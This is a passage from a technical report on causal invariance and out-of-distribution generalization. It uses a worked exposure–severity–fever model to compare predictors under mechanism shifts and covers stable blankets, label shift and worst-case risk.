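For a single feature, the best coefficient is the feature's covariance with $Y$ divided by the feature's variance, which is $1/1 = 1$ for exposure and $2/3$ for fever. When both features are available, exposure predicts severity with error variance 1, and fever measures severity with error variance 1. Because these error variances are equal, ordinary training weights the features equally, in $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$.

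Now suppose the fever equation at deployment is $X_2 := -Y + N_2$, so worse infections lower the temperature. Each table entry gives the predictor's error, then its risk. The calculations use the fact that $Y$ has variance 2 and is independent of $N_2$.

| Predictor | Training, $X_2 := Y + N_2$ | Deployment, $X_2 := -Y + N_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $N_Y$; risk $1$ | $N_Y$; risk $1$ |
| $\tfrac23 X_2$ | $\tfrac13 Y - \tfrac23 N_2$; risk $\tfrac29 + \tfrac49 = \tfrac23$ | $\tfrac53 Y - \tfrac23 N_2$; risk $\tfrac{50}{9} + \tfrac49 = 6$ |
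| $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ | $\tfrac12 N_Y - \tfrac12 N_2$; risk $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ | $X_1 + \tfrac32 N_Y - \tfrac12 N_2$; risk $1 + \tfrac94 + \tfrac14 = 3.5$ |
| $0$ (no features) | $Y$; risk $2$ | $Y$; risk $2$ |

Of the three predictors that use any features, the one that uses only exposure performs worst in training, but it performs best of all at deployment. The other two do worse there than a predictor that uses no features.

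Fever is as informative in the new environment as it was in training. Retraining on data from there would give $\tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2$, which again has risk $\tfrac12$. The old predictor fails because it still uses the relationship between fever and the target that held in training.

If a stuck thermometer instead fixes $X_2$ at a value $c$, the two-feature predictor's error is

$$Y - \tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 c = \tfrac12 X_1 + N_Y - \tfrac12 c,$$

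so its risk is $\tfrac14 + 1 + \tfrac{c^2}{4} = 1.25 + \tfrac{c^2}{4}$. At $c = 3$ this is the 3.5 found earlier. It grows without limit as $c$ does, and the same happens to any linear predictor that gives fever a nonzero weight. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the same comparison for linear models in general: the risk of regression on the causes never exceeds the largest permitted noise variance, while weight on an effect can make the risk arbitrarily large.

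When $c = 0$, fever contributes nothing to the prediction, which becomes $\tfrac12 X_1$, and the risk is 1.25 instead of 1. Deleting the fever term from a trained predictor is therefore not enough. The weight on exposure was fitted together with the weight on fever, so it has to be refitted without fever.

### What the weight on fever contains

Bayes' rule shows where the trained weights come from:

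$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto p(y \mid x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid y).$$

The first factor is the severity mechanism and the second is the fever mechanism. A predictor that uses fever has to work backwards from the effect to the target, so it depends on how the effect was produced. If the fever equation is $X_2 := aY + N_2$ and $N_2$ has variance $s^2$, the best weight on fever is

$$\frac{a}{a^2 + s^2}.$$

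In training, $a = 1$ and $s^2 = 1$, so the weight is $\tfrac12$. It is $-\tfrac12$ for the reversed equation and $\tfrac1{10}$ for a thermometer with three times the noise. ERM estimates the weight from the training data, and the predictor keeps using that estimate after $a$ and $s^2$ change. The predictor that uses only exposure has one weight, the coefficient on exposure in the severity equation.

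Not every change to the fever equation does harm. With slope $a$ and the original noise, the trained predictor has risk

$$\frac{(1-a)^2 + (2-a)^2 + 1}{4},$$

which is 0.5 at the training value $a = 1$ and only 0.375 at $a = 1.5$. A stronger response to infection makes the trained predictor more accurate, although its weights are no longer the best ones. What it lacks is a guarantee.

The weight on fever can also become wrong when the fever equation hasn't changed. In the original version of the running model, Arjovsky and colleagues give $N_1$ and $N_Y$ a common variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Exposure then predicts severity poorly, while fever still measures it with error variance 1. With equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM gives $\tfrac1{16} X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16} X_2$. Its average training risk is 0.94, compared with 15 for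 exposure alone. But in a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, its risk is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for exposure alone. The best weight on fever differs between environments, but the best prediction from exposure alone is $X_1$ in all of them.

### Why ordinary training uses unstable features

In the running model, ERM gives fever a weight because this lowers the training risk. Start from the predictor $X_1$, whose error is $N_Y$. Fever equals $X_1 + N_Y + N_2$, so it carries information about exactly the part of severity that exposure misses. Adding $wX_2$ to the predictor gives a training risk of

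$$\mathbb{E}\big[(N_Y - wX_2)^2\big] = 1 - 2w + 3w^2,$$

which is below 1 for any $w$ between 0 and $\tfrac23$. The lowest value is $\tfrac23$, at $w = \tfrac13$, and adjusting the weight on exposure as well brings the risk down to $\tfrac12$. Leaving fever out would be optimal only if it were uncorrelated with $N_Y$, which is rarely true of an effect of the target.

Pooling data from several environments doesn't reliably fix this. If half of the patients follow $X_2 := Y + N_2$ and half follow $X_2 := -Y + N_2$, the correlations cancel and linear regression gives fever no weight. With a 90/10 split, the weight is still 0.34.

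Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a similar model in which the slope $a$ varies randomly across environments. They prove that if the slopes average zero, regression on the pooled data has, on average, at least as high a risk in a new environment as regression on the invariant features. The same holds for any other average if the slopes vary enough. In the running model, suppose that deployment slopes average 1, the training value, and have variance $V$. The trained predictor's average risk is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V$, so predicting from exposure alone is better on average only if $V$ exceeds 1.

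This explanation doesn't cover the cow and camel example. If the animal's shape determines the label, a network can classify every training image correctly from shape alone. Ahuja and colleagues think that most datasets with human labels are like this. Yet *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that ERM can rely on an unstable feature even when a simple linear rule on the stable feature fits perfectly and the unstable one predicts the label only part of the time.

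A small example from Ahuja and colleagues shows how. Let shape $s$ be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let background $b$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A classifier that answers "cow" when $s + \tfrac12 b$ is at least $\tfrac34$ is right for all four combinations of $s$ and $b$, so its training error is zero and gives no reason to prefer a classifier without $b$. But if a new environment contains a very green landscape with $b = 2$, a camel standing there scores 1 and is classified as a cow.

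The training algorithm determines which of the many perfect classifiers we end up with. In this example, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, drives the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight toward zero, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when the background matches the animal 90% of the time, this ratio is still at least 0.09 at a point in training when a penalty on the variance of the classifier's output would have brought it below 0.001.

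The outcome can be worse when the label depends on its inputs in a more complicated way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses neural networks learning a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, when a simpler feature also correlates with the label. During training, the simpler feature competes with the one the label depends on and eventually suppresses it. The paper proves that this is inevitable when the correlation is as strong as possible.

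### What can change while the rule stays the same

A stable distribution of the target given its parents doesn't imply that the parents themselves have a stable distribution. Some methods for adapting to new environments look for a representation of the features that has the same distribution everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this rules out the right answer in their example, because exposure varies more in one environment than in the other. A combination $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ has variance

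$$\sigma^2\big[(w_1 + w_2)^2 + w_2^2\big] + w_2^2,$$

and the only way to make this equal at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ is to set both weights to zero.

In the yeast data, one gene's distribution changed, but its conditional distribution given a second gene appeared stable. Peters and colleagues found that the activity of the gene YMR321C was clearly more variable in strains with a deleted gene than in normal ones. Once they took the activity of the second gene, YPL273W, into account, they detected no significant difference. This is consistent with invariance but doesn't prove it, because the test could have missed a difference.

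The risk of a stable rule can also change. Suppose severity varies more among heavily exposed patients, say $Y := X_1 + X_1 N_Y$. The best prediction from exposure is still $X_1$, even when the distribution of exposure changes. But its risk is the average of $X_1^2$, so doubling everyone's exposure raises the risk from 1 to 4.

Even when the mechanism is stable, predictions can have large errors at values of the parents that training didn't include. Under the proposition, the conditional distributions agree where both exist, but a model may not have learned them there. Suppose that all training exposures lie between 0 and 1, where expected severity equals exposure, and that expected severity levels off at 1 for higher exposures. A straight line that matches expected severity exactly in training predicts 5 at an exposure of 5, where expected severity is 1. Its risk there is $16 + 1 = 17$,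 even though the severity mechanism hasn't changed.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that this problem has no general solution. If the mechanism could be any continuous function, then for every predictor there is some model that matches the training distribution perfectly and makes the predictor's worst-case risk exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount. Assumptions about the function can limit this excess. If the function is linear, training data that vary enough determine it everywhere. If there are no hidden common causes, the function's slope never exceeds $K$, and no new point is further than $\delta$ from the training range, the excess is at most $4\delta^2K^2$. For the exposure of 5, with $K = 1$ and $\delta = 4$, the bound is 64 and the actual excess is 16.

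Assuming linearity helps less in classification than in regression. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if a gap separates the two classes in training, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error once the causal features move outside their training range. Many lines pass through the gap, and they classify some points outside that range differently. Class labels show only which side of the line each point is on, so they don't determine its slope the way training values do in regression.

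Finally, the proposition is about direct causes. Peters and colleagues note that it need not hold for a target's ancestors in general. Suppose that exposure $X_1$ affects severity only through the amount of virus in the blood, $M$:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad M := X_1 + N_M, \qquad Y := M + N_Y,$$

with all noise variances equal to 1. Predicting severity from exposure has risk 2, from the errors $N_M$ and $N_Y$. A drug then makes the viral load independent of exposure, so that $M := N_M$. Predicting from exposure now has risk 3, which is worse than the 2 one gets by ignoring it, while predicting from viral load has risk 1 both before and after.

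Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model contains. In the running model, exposure is a direct cause of severity because the model leaves out viral load. The drug changes only the viral-load mechanism in the larger model, which includes that variable, but it changes the severity mechanism in the running model, so the proposition no longer applies there.

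## Which other predictors hold, and how can this be read off a causal graph?

The causal parents of the target are usually one invariant feature set among several. For example, when only the exposure equation changes in the running model, the trained predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ is as safe as predicting from exposure alone and has half the risk. Fever is an effect of severity, and an effect can reliably predict its cause as long as the process that produces the effect hasn't changed. If we know which mechanisms shifted, a causal graph shows which features are safe to use.

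### Adding the shift to the graph

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, represent differences between two populations by adding a node to the causal graph for each variable whose function or noise distribution might differ, with an arrow from the node to that variable. They call the result a selection diagram, although it represents differences between populations, not biased sampling from one of them. Kostin and colleagues merge these nodes into a single shift node $s$, with an arrow to every variable in the shift set.

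Let $s = 0$ stand for training and $s = 1$ for deployment, and imagine that a coin toss chooses between them. Each variable with an arrow from $s$ uses its training mechanism when $s = 0$ and its deployment mechanism when $s = 1$. This gives one larger SCM, and each environment is its distribution given a value of $s$. A feature set $S$ is therefore invariant if

$$P(Y \mid X_S, s = 0) = P(Y \mid X_S, s = 1),$$

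which means that $Y$ is independent of $s$ given $X_S$. By the d-separation theorem, this holds whenever $S$ d-separates $Y$ from $s$. To test a feature set, we list the paths from $s$ to $Y$ and check that the set blocks every one.

The table gives the result for the running model, whose graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. "Yes" means the set d-separates severity from the shift node.

| Shifted mechanisms | $\{\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_2\}$ | $\{X_1, X_2\}$ |
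|---|---|---|---|---|
| exposure, $X_1$ | no | yes | no | yes |
| fever, $X_2$ | yes | yes | no | no |
| exposure and fever | no | yes | no | no |
| severity, $Y$ | no | no | no | no |

When exposure shifts, the only path from $s$ to $Y$ is $s \to X_1 \to Y$. A feature set blocks this path if it contains $X_1$, whether or not it also contains fever.

When fever shifts, the path is $s \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$. Fever is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we use fever as a feature. If we do, a high reading could mean a severe infection or a thermometer that reads high, and how likely each explanation is depends on the environment. Even the empty set of features is invariant in this row, because the overall distribution of severity doesn't change.

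When severity itself shifts, the arrow $s \to Y$ has no feature on it that could block it.

The column for $\{X_1\}$ has a "yes" wherever the target's mechanism is unshifted, which matches the previous section's result about parents. Conditioning on the parents blocks every path that reaches $Y$ through a parent. Any path that reaches $Y$ through a child is already blocked by a collider, and conditioning on the parents does not unblock it.

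Applying the test requires knowing where the arrows from $s$ go, and data often can't settle this. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York. Scores for language skill differ between the two cities. Skill doesn't affect the treatment or its outcome, but it is a proxy for age, which neither study measured. If New Yorkers merely acquire the skill at a younger age, the average treatment effect from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it may not, because age can affect how people respond to the treatment. The scores fit both explanations, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transferring results requires knowledge of the mechanisms behind the difference. Leaving out an arrow from $s$ to a variable means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both places.

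An arrow from $s$ also shows only that a mechanism changes, not how. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) raised this objection to an earlier version of the approach, because conditional independence can't express that a mechanism's noise has changed while its function has stayed the same. In the running model, a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high and a thermometer stuck at 3 both give the arrow $s \to X_2$. The test rejects fever in both cases, although subtracting 2 would make the first thermometer as useful as before.

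### Faithfulness

A set that passes the test is invariant, but a set that fails may also be invariant if the parameters in the equations happen to cancel. The faithfulness assumption rules this out by requiring that the distribution have only the conditional independences that d-separation implies.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml, in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020), give an example of such a coincidence. In the notation of the running model, let exposure also raise fever directly:

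$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := X_1 + Y + N_2.$$

If exposure shifts, $\{X_2\}$ fails the test because it leaves the path $s \to X_1 \to Y$ open. Yet the best prediction from fever is $\tfrac12 X_2$ with risk $\tfrac12$, however much exposure varies, because exposure cancels in the error $Y - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac12(N_Y - N_2)$. This stability depends on the exact numbers. If $N_2$ has variance 2 instead of 1, raising the variance of exposure from 1 to 4 changes the best coefficient on fever from $\tfrac37$ to $\tfrac9{19}$.

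Gamella and Heinze-Deml present this as a case where faithfulness holds but is not enough. Faithfulness already fails here without the shift node $s$, because severity and exposure are independent given fever although an arrow joins severity and exposure. But a different change to the original running model shows that their point is right. Let the variance of exposure rise from 1 to 2, and let the fever equation become $X_2 := \tfrac76 Y + N_2$, where $N_2$ now has variance $\tfrac76$. Each environment has only the conditional independence that its graph implies. Yet severity given fever is normal with mean $\tfrac23 X_2$ and variance $\tfrac23$ in both environments, because the two changes offset each other. Faithfulness must therefore cover the graph that includes $s$. Under that assumption, the invariant sets are exactly the sets that pass the test.

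Gamella and Heinze-Deml conjecture that exceptions have probability zero when the model's parameters come from a continuous distribution. Kostin and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with additive shifts. The risk changes for every feature set that fails the test, except at parameter values in a set of measure zero. Coincidental invariance is also of little use for prediction in further environments. In the compensating example, a further rise in the variance of exposure would break it.

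### The stable blanket

Kostin and colleagues turn their skin-cancer example, with two causes and two symptoms, into a model with four features:

$$X_1 := N_1 + \mu_1, \quad X_2 := N_2 + \mu_2, \quad Y := X_1 + X_2 + N_Y,$$
$$X_3 := Y + N_3 + \mu_3, \quad X_4 := Y + N_4 + \mu_4.$$

The noise terms are independent and uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, so they have mean 0 and variance 1. Every $\mu$ is 0 in training. At deployment $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ all equal $t$, while $\mu_4$ is still 0. The shift node therefore points to both causes and to the symptom $X_3$, but not to the symptom $X_4$.

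Two of the 16 possible feature sets pass the test, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2, X_4\}$. An invariant set has to contain $X_1$ and $X_2$ to block the paths through them. It can't contain $X_3$, because conditioning on $X_3$ would open the path $s \to X_3 \leftarrow Y$.

| Feature set | Best predictor in training | Error in training | Risk in training | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$ | $X_1 + X_2$ | $N_Y$ | $1$ | yes |
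| $\{1,2,4\}$ | $\tfrac12(X_1 + X_2 + X_4)$ | $\tfrac12(N_Y - N_4)$ | $\tfrac12$ | yes |
| $\{1,2,3,4\}$ | $\tfrac13(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4)$ | $\tfrac13(N_Y - N_3 - N_4)$ | $\tfrac13$ | no |

The risks of the two invariant sets do not change with $t$. Using the unshifted symptom halves the risk compared with predicting from the parents alone, without making the predictor less stable. The predictor with all four features has the lowest risk in training, but its risk grows with the shift, as the next section describes.

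The set $\{1,2,4\}$ is this model's stable blanket, a concept from *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019). If there are no hidden common causes and the target's mechanism is unshifted, we can find the stable blanket by dropping every shifted child of the target, along with all of that child's descendants, and keeping the other features.

The kept features always pass the test. No dropped feature is a parent of a kept one, because any child of a dropped feature is also a descendant of a shifted child and gets dropped too. We can therefore delete the dropped features, and the remaining equations still form a complete SCM. Once we condition on all the kept features, a path from $s$ to $Y$ can stay open only if every feature along it is a collider. Two neighbours on a path can't both be colliders, since the arrow between them points to only one.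 The only possible open path is $s \to C \leftarrow Y$, where $C$ is a shifted child of $Y$, and we have dropped all such children.

Any set that contains a dropped feature fails the test, because conditioning on a shifted child or one of its descendants opens the path $s \to C \leftarrow Y$. So every set that passes is a subset of the stable blanket. Under squared error, adding features never raises the risk of the best predictor, so the blanket has the lowest risk of all the sets that pass, in every environment with the same shift set. Pfister and colleagues prove this optimality.

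The size of the stable blanket depends on which variables shift. If every child of the target shifts, the blanket predicts exactly as well as the target's parents, while if no child shifts, no predictors have to be excluded.

Kostin and colleagues use the name for all the kept features, and this report does the same. Pfister and colleagues use it for the smallest subset that contains all the information the kept features carry about the target. This subset consists of the target's parents, its kept children and the other parents of those children. The two versions give the same predictions when data are unlimited.

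A stable predictor that uses a child of $Y$ may also need that child's other parents, which are easy to overlook. Suppose that hot weather $W$ raises body temperature in the running model, so that $X_2 := Y + W + N_2$, where $W$ is independent of severity and has mean 0 and variance 1 in training. Deployment is in summer, when $W$ has mean 2. The fever mechanism hasn't changed, but $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is not invariant, because conditioning on fever opens the path $s \to W \to X_2 \leftarrow Y$. The best training predictor from those two features is $\tfrac23 X_1 + \tfrac13 X_2$, and its risk rises from 0.67 to 1.11, which is worse than predicting from exposure alone. If we add weather as a feature, the best predictor becomes $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 (X_2 - W)$, with risk $\tfrac12$ in both seasons. The predictor that uses fever is therefore stable only if it also includes weather, even though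 weather alone doesn't help predict severity.

Ordinary training can approach the stable blanket if the training environments differ enough. Pfister and colleagues prove, for linear models under some conditions, that as the shifts in training grow without limit, regression on the pooled data gives features outside the blanket a weight of zero. In the running model, suppose that each training environment adds its own constant to fever and that these constants have mean 0 and variance $v$. The weights on exposure and fever are then

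$$\frac{1+v}{2+v} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2+v}.$$

At $v = 8$ the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A small weight on fever can still harm predictions if the shift at deployment is much larger than any in training.

Choosing the stable blanket over the parents requires more assumptions. The parents are invariant whichever features shift, but the blanket is invariant only for the shift set we used to find it. If $X_4$ also shifted by 2 in the four-feature model, the predictor from $\{1,2,4\}$ would have risk 1.5, compared with 1 for the parents. In the skin-cancer example, a doctor would have to know that the second symptom looks the same in both populations. A later section covers how to find invariant sets without a graph, which requires data from several environments.

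### When the target causes the features

Schölkopf and colleagues call a prediction task causal if the features cause the target, and anticausal if the target causes the features. Their example of an anticausal task is recognising handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, think most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

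Whether a task is causal or anticausal depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If photographs of skin lesions are labelled with biopsy results, editing the photographs could not have changed the labels, so the task is anticausal. If a doctor labels the same photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at them, the edits could have changed the labels, so the task is causal. By this test, digit recognition becomes causal when the labels come from people who read the digits after they were written. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that some cases have no single correct answer, such as when the label comes from an expert who almost always agrees with the biopsy.

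In a purely anticausal task, the target has no parents among the features, so predicting from its parents gives everyone the same prediction. Any useful information in the stable blanket therefore comes from the target's effects. For example, a new hospital might record one symptom differently while the prevalence of the disease stays the same. The stable blanket then consists of the other symptoms, except any that the changed symptom affects.

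Label shift is harder to deal with. If the prevalence of the disease changes, the graph is $s \to Y \to X$, and no feature set is invariant. But conditioning on $Y$ blocks the path from $s$ to $X$, so the distribution of the features given the target, $P(X \mid Y)$, is the same in both environments. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the causal case $s \to X \to Y$, where $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable.

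For example, suppose that a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and in 10% of people without it. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The symptom occurs in 80 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so the probability of disease given the symptom is $80/170$, or 47%. At a screening clinic, only 10 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The symptom occurs in 8 of them and in 99 of the 990 healthy patients, so the probability is $8/107$, or 7.5%. The symptom is equally common among ill people in both places, and likewise among healthy people, but a model trained at the hospital overstates the risk for clinic patients with the symptom by a factor of about six.

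Schölkopf and colleagues correct for this with Bayes' rule. Writing $P'$ for the new environment,

$$P'(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P'(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P'(y')}.$$

For a yes-or-no target, this means multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old prior odds. The odds of disease were 1 to 9 at the hospital and are 1 to 99 at the clinic, so the ratio is $\tfrac1{11}$. The hospital model's odds of 80 to 90 become 80 to 990, which is again a probability of 7.5%. The correction uses only the model's output and the two prevalences, so the model doesn't have to be retrained, provided its probabilities were accurate at the hospital.

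Sometimes even the new prevalence can come from data without labels. If a fraction $\pi$ of the clinic's patients are ill, the fraction with the symptom is

$$0.8\pi + 0.1(1 - \pi) = 0.1 + 0.7\pi.$$

If 10.7% of patients have the symptom, then $\pi = 0.01$. Schölkopf and colleagues show that this method works whenever different distributions of the target lead to different distributions of the features, which here means that the symptom must not be equally common in ill and healthy people. The method also assumes that only the prevalence changed. The clinic would see the same 10.7% if the prevalence were still 10% but only 17% of ill patients had the symptom recorded. The probability of disease given the symptom would then be 16%.

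In this example, the distribution of the features alone contains information about how to predict the target. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that this is typical of anticausal tasks and does not happen in causal ones, where the mechanism is independent of the distribution of its inputs, the features. They conclude that extra unlabelled examples can improve an anticausal predictor but give no information about the relationship to be learned in a causal task.

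Stability of $P(X \mid Y)$ is an assumption too. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that hospitals actually differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes. $P(X \mid Y)$ is still stable if those causes affect the symptoms only through the disease. But smoking causes lung cancer and also causes coughing directly. Where more people smoke, more people without cancer cough, so the correction by Bayes' rule uses the wrong rates of coughing. Adding smoking to the features solves this problem because it blocks the path from the shift node. Smoking and cough together then form an invariant set, provided the mechanisms for cancer and cough are unchanged.

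Lasko and colleagues' second objection is that medical records contain what clinicians decided to measure, and those decisions depend on local habits, equipment and financial incentives. They therefore doubt that any recorded variable is stable across hospitals. If they are right, $s$ points to every recorded symptom in the graph and the stable blanket contains none of them, so no choice of recorded features would solve the problem. They know of no experiment that measures how much of the failure between hospitals comes from such causes and how much from avoidable modeling errors.

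## Is the predictor that holds everywhere the best one to deploy?

An invariant feature set gives the same prediction rule in every environment, but the rule may be a poor one. In the running model, when only the fever equation can change, predicting a severity of 0 for every patient is invariant but has risk 2. Predicting from exposure alone has risk 1 in every environment, and the trained predictor $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ has risk $\tfrac12$ as long as the thermometer works. Which one to deploy depends on how likely the thermometer is to fail and how badly it might do so.

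### The worst-case argument

The main argument for invariant predictors concerns worst-case risk, the largest expected loss over a stated class of environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version of it. Let $f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the best prediction from a feature set $S$. The argument has three premises:

1. $f_S$ is the same in every environment in the class.
2. Every environment $P$ in the class has a counterpart $P'$, also in the class. $X_S$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in both, but in $P'$ the other features add no information about $Y$ once $X_S$ is known.
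3. The loss is squared error, so in any one environment the conditional mean of $Y$ given all the features has the lowest risk.

Now take any predictor $g$ and any environment $P$. In the counterpart $P'$, the best prediction from all the features is $f_S$, so $g$ can't do better than $f_S$ there. The risk of $f_S$ depends only on $X_S$ and $Y$, so it is the same in $P'$ as in $P$. Therefore

$$R_{P'}(g) \;\ge\; R_{P'}(f_S) \;=\; R_P(f_S).$$

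Whatever risk $f_S$ has in one environment, any other predictor $g$ has at least that risk in another, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than $f_S$.

In the running model with $S = \{X_1\}$, fixing the thermometer at 0 gives the counterpart of any environment. If the thermometer might get stuck, no predictor can guarantee a risk below 1. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a single environment of this kind is enough when the target's noise is added to a function of its causes, because the risk of predicting from the causes is then the same in every environment.

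Other predictors may have the same worst-case risk and lower risk in other environments. Suppose the only possible failure is a thermometer stuck at 3. We could predict $X_1$ when the reading is exactly 3, and $\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$ otherwise. This rule has risk 1 with the stuck thermometer and $\tfrac12$ with a working one, so it is never worse than predicting from exposure alone. Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal function is the only optimal linear predictor if the features can vary without limit in every direction.

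The argument also doesn't tell us which invariant set to use. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues define their class as all distributions that keep $P(Y \mid X_S)$ fixed, apart from a technical condition, so the counterparts exist automatically. But *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) points out that this class depends on the invariant set. If $S$ is empty, the class contains every environment with the same overall distribution of severity, including ones where exposure has no effect. Predicting 0 for everyone is then worst-case optimal, although an SCM with a fixed severity equation rules out the environments where exposure has no effect.

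If the class instead comes from interventions on an SCM, the counterparts may not exist. Suppose a nurse's rating combines the severity she observes with the thermometer reading, so that $X_3 := Y + X_2 + N_3$, where $N_3$ is independent noise with variance 1. Only the thermometer can change. The stable blanket leaves out both the reading and the rating, which is its descendant, so it contains only exposure and has risk 1. But the predictor

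$$\tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 (X_3 - X_2)$$

has error $\tfrac12(N_Y - N_3)$ and therefore risk $\tfrac12$, whatever the thermometer does. No counterpart exists because the rating always depends on severity, even when the thermometer is stuck.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) reports that using all the stable features does not always minimize worst-case risk, and proposes estimating the worst-case risk of each subset and choosing the one with the lowest. Kühne and colleagues give conditions under which the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors, and show by examples that these conditions can't in general be dropped.

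### Testing a stronger claim

Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that three properties of a predictor are equivalent: being invariant across all permitted environments, having the lowest worst-case risk, and predicting the target's conditional mean given the target's parents.

Their definition of a permitted intervention is broad enough to make this true. It lets us fix every feature at once, at any values $x$ we like. Let $m(x)$ be the expected value of $Y$ given the parents' values in $x$. With all the features fixed, $Y$ varies only because of its noise, so the best prediction is $m(x)$, and an invariant predictor must give $m(x)$ at $x$. If the noise also has the largest permitted variance, $\sigma^2_{\max}$, a predictor $v$ has risk

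$$\sigma^2_{\max} + \big(v(x) - m(x)\big)^2.$$

The worst-case risk of $m$ is $\sigma^2_{\max}$, so any predictor that differs from $m$ at some $x$ has a higher worst-case risk. Both invariance and worst-case optimality therefore require $v = m$ everywhere.

This proof assumes that we can fix every feature at every value, and the equivalence fails if some features are protected from intervention. Take the four-feature model from the previous section, with causes $X_1$ and $X_2$ and symptoms $X_3$ and $X_4$, and suppose the mechanism of $X_4$ can't change. The set $\{1,2,4\}$ is then invariant and has risk $\tfrac12$, while the parents have risk 1. This set is also worst-case optimal, because we can construct each environment's counterpart by fixing $X_3$. The optimal predictor here therefore uses $X_4$, an effect of the target.

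The rule that predicts 0 for everyone shows that invariance doesn't guarantee a low worst-case risk, either. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where regression on no features is invariant across the training environments but predicts weakly.

### What stability costs

In the four-feature model, both causes and the symptom $X_3$ shift by $t$ at deployment. The predictor trained on all four features is $\tfrac13(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4)$, and its error at deployment is

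$$Y - \tfrac13\big(X_1 + X_2 + (Y + N_3 + t) + (Y + N_4)\big) = \tfrac13\big(N_Y - N_3 - N_4 - t\big).$$

Its risk is therefore $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{t^2}{9}$, as Kostin and colleagues report. The shifts in the two causes change the prediction and the target by the same amount, so they cancel in the error, and only the shift in the symptom raises the risk.

| Shift $t$ | All four features | $\{1,2,4\}$ | Parents $\{1,2\}$ |
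|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.45 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.5 | 1 |

The full model is the best of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.22, and it beats predicting from the parents alone until about 2.45. The standard deviation of $X_3$ in training is 2, so the symptom has to shift by more than one standard deviation before predicting from the causes alone is better than using the full model. A shift that large would be noticeable in many applications, even without labels.

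The likelihood of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose that $t$ is 0 in nine hospitals out of ten and 3 in the tenth. The full model's average risk is then 0.43, which is lower than the 0.5 of $\{1,2,4\}$, although its risk in the tenth hospital is 1.33. Someone who deploys the model in all ten hospitals and wants the fewest errors overall should use the full model, but someone responsible for the tenth hospital might not. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) finds a similar pattern in simulations with random linear interventions. The ordinary regression gets worse first in the least favourable cases, and the paper concludes that non-causal predictors can be close to optimal when shifts are mild.

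Worst-case risk is a more natural standard when people react to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour, where colour is correlated with claims but doesn't cause them. Customers who learn this can choose a colour that lowers their premium without making an accident any less likely. The predictor's weight on colour then causes the shift, and it may be impossible to estimate the size of that shift from past data. If customers add safety features instead, they lower both the premium and the actual risk.

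Predicting from the causes protects the insurer from this kind of gaming. But Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is at least as good for the insurer under two common classes of customer objectives. The blanket can include effects of the target that customers can't manipulate. The proof assumes that the insurer knows which features customers can change, though not exactly what they want.

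### Protecting against shifts of limited size

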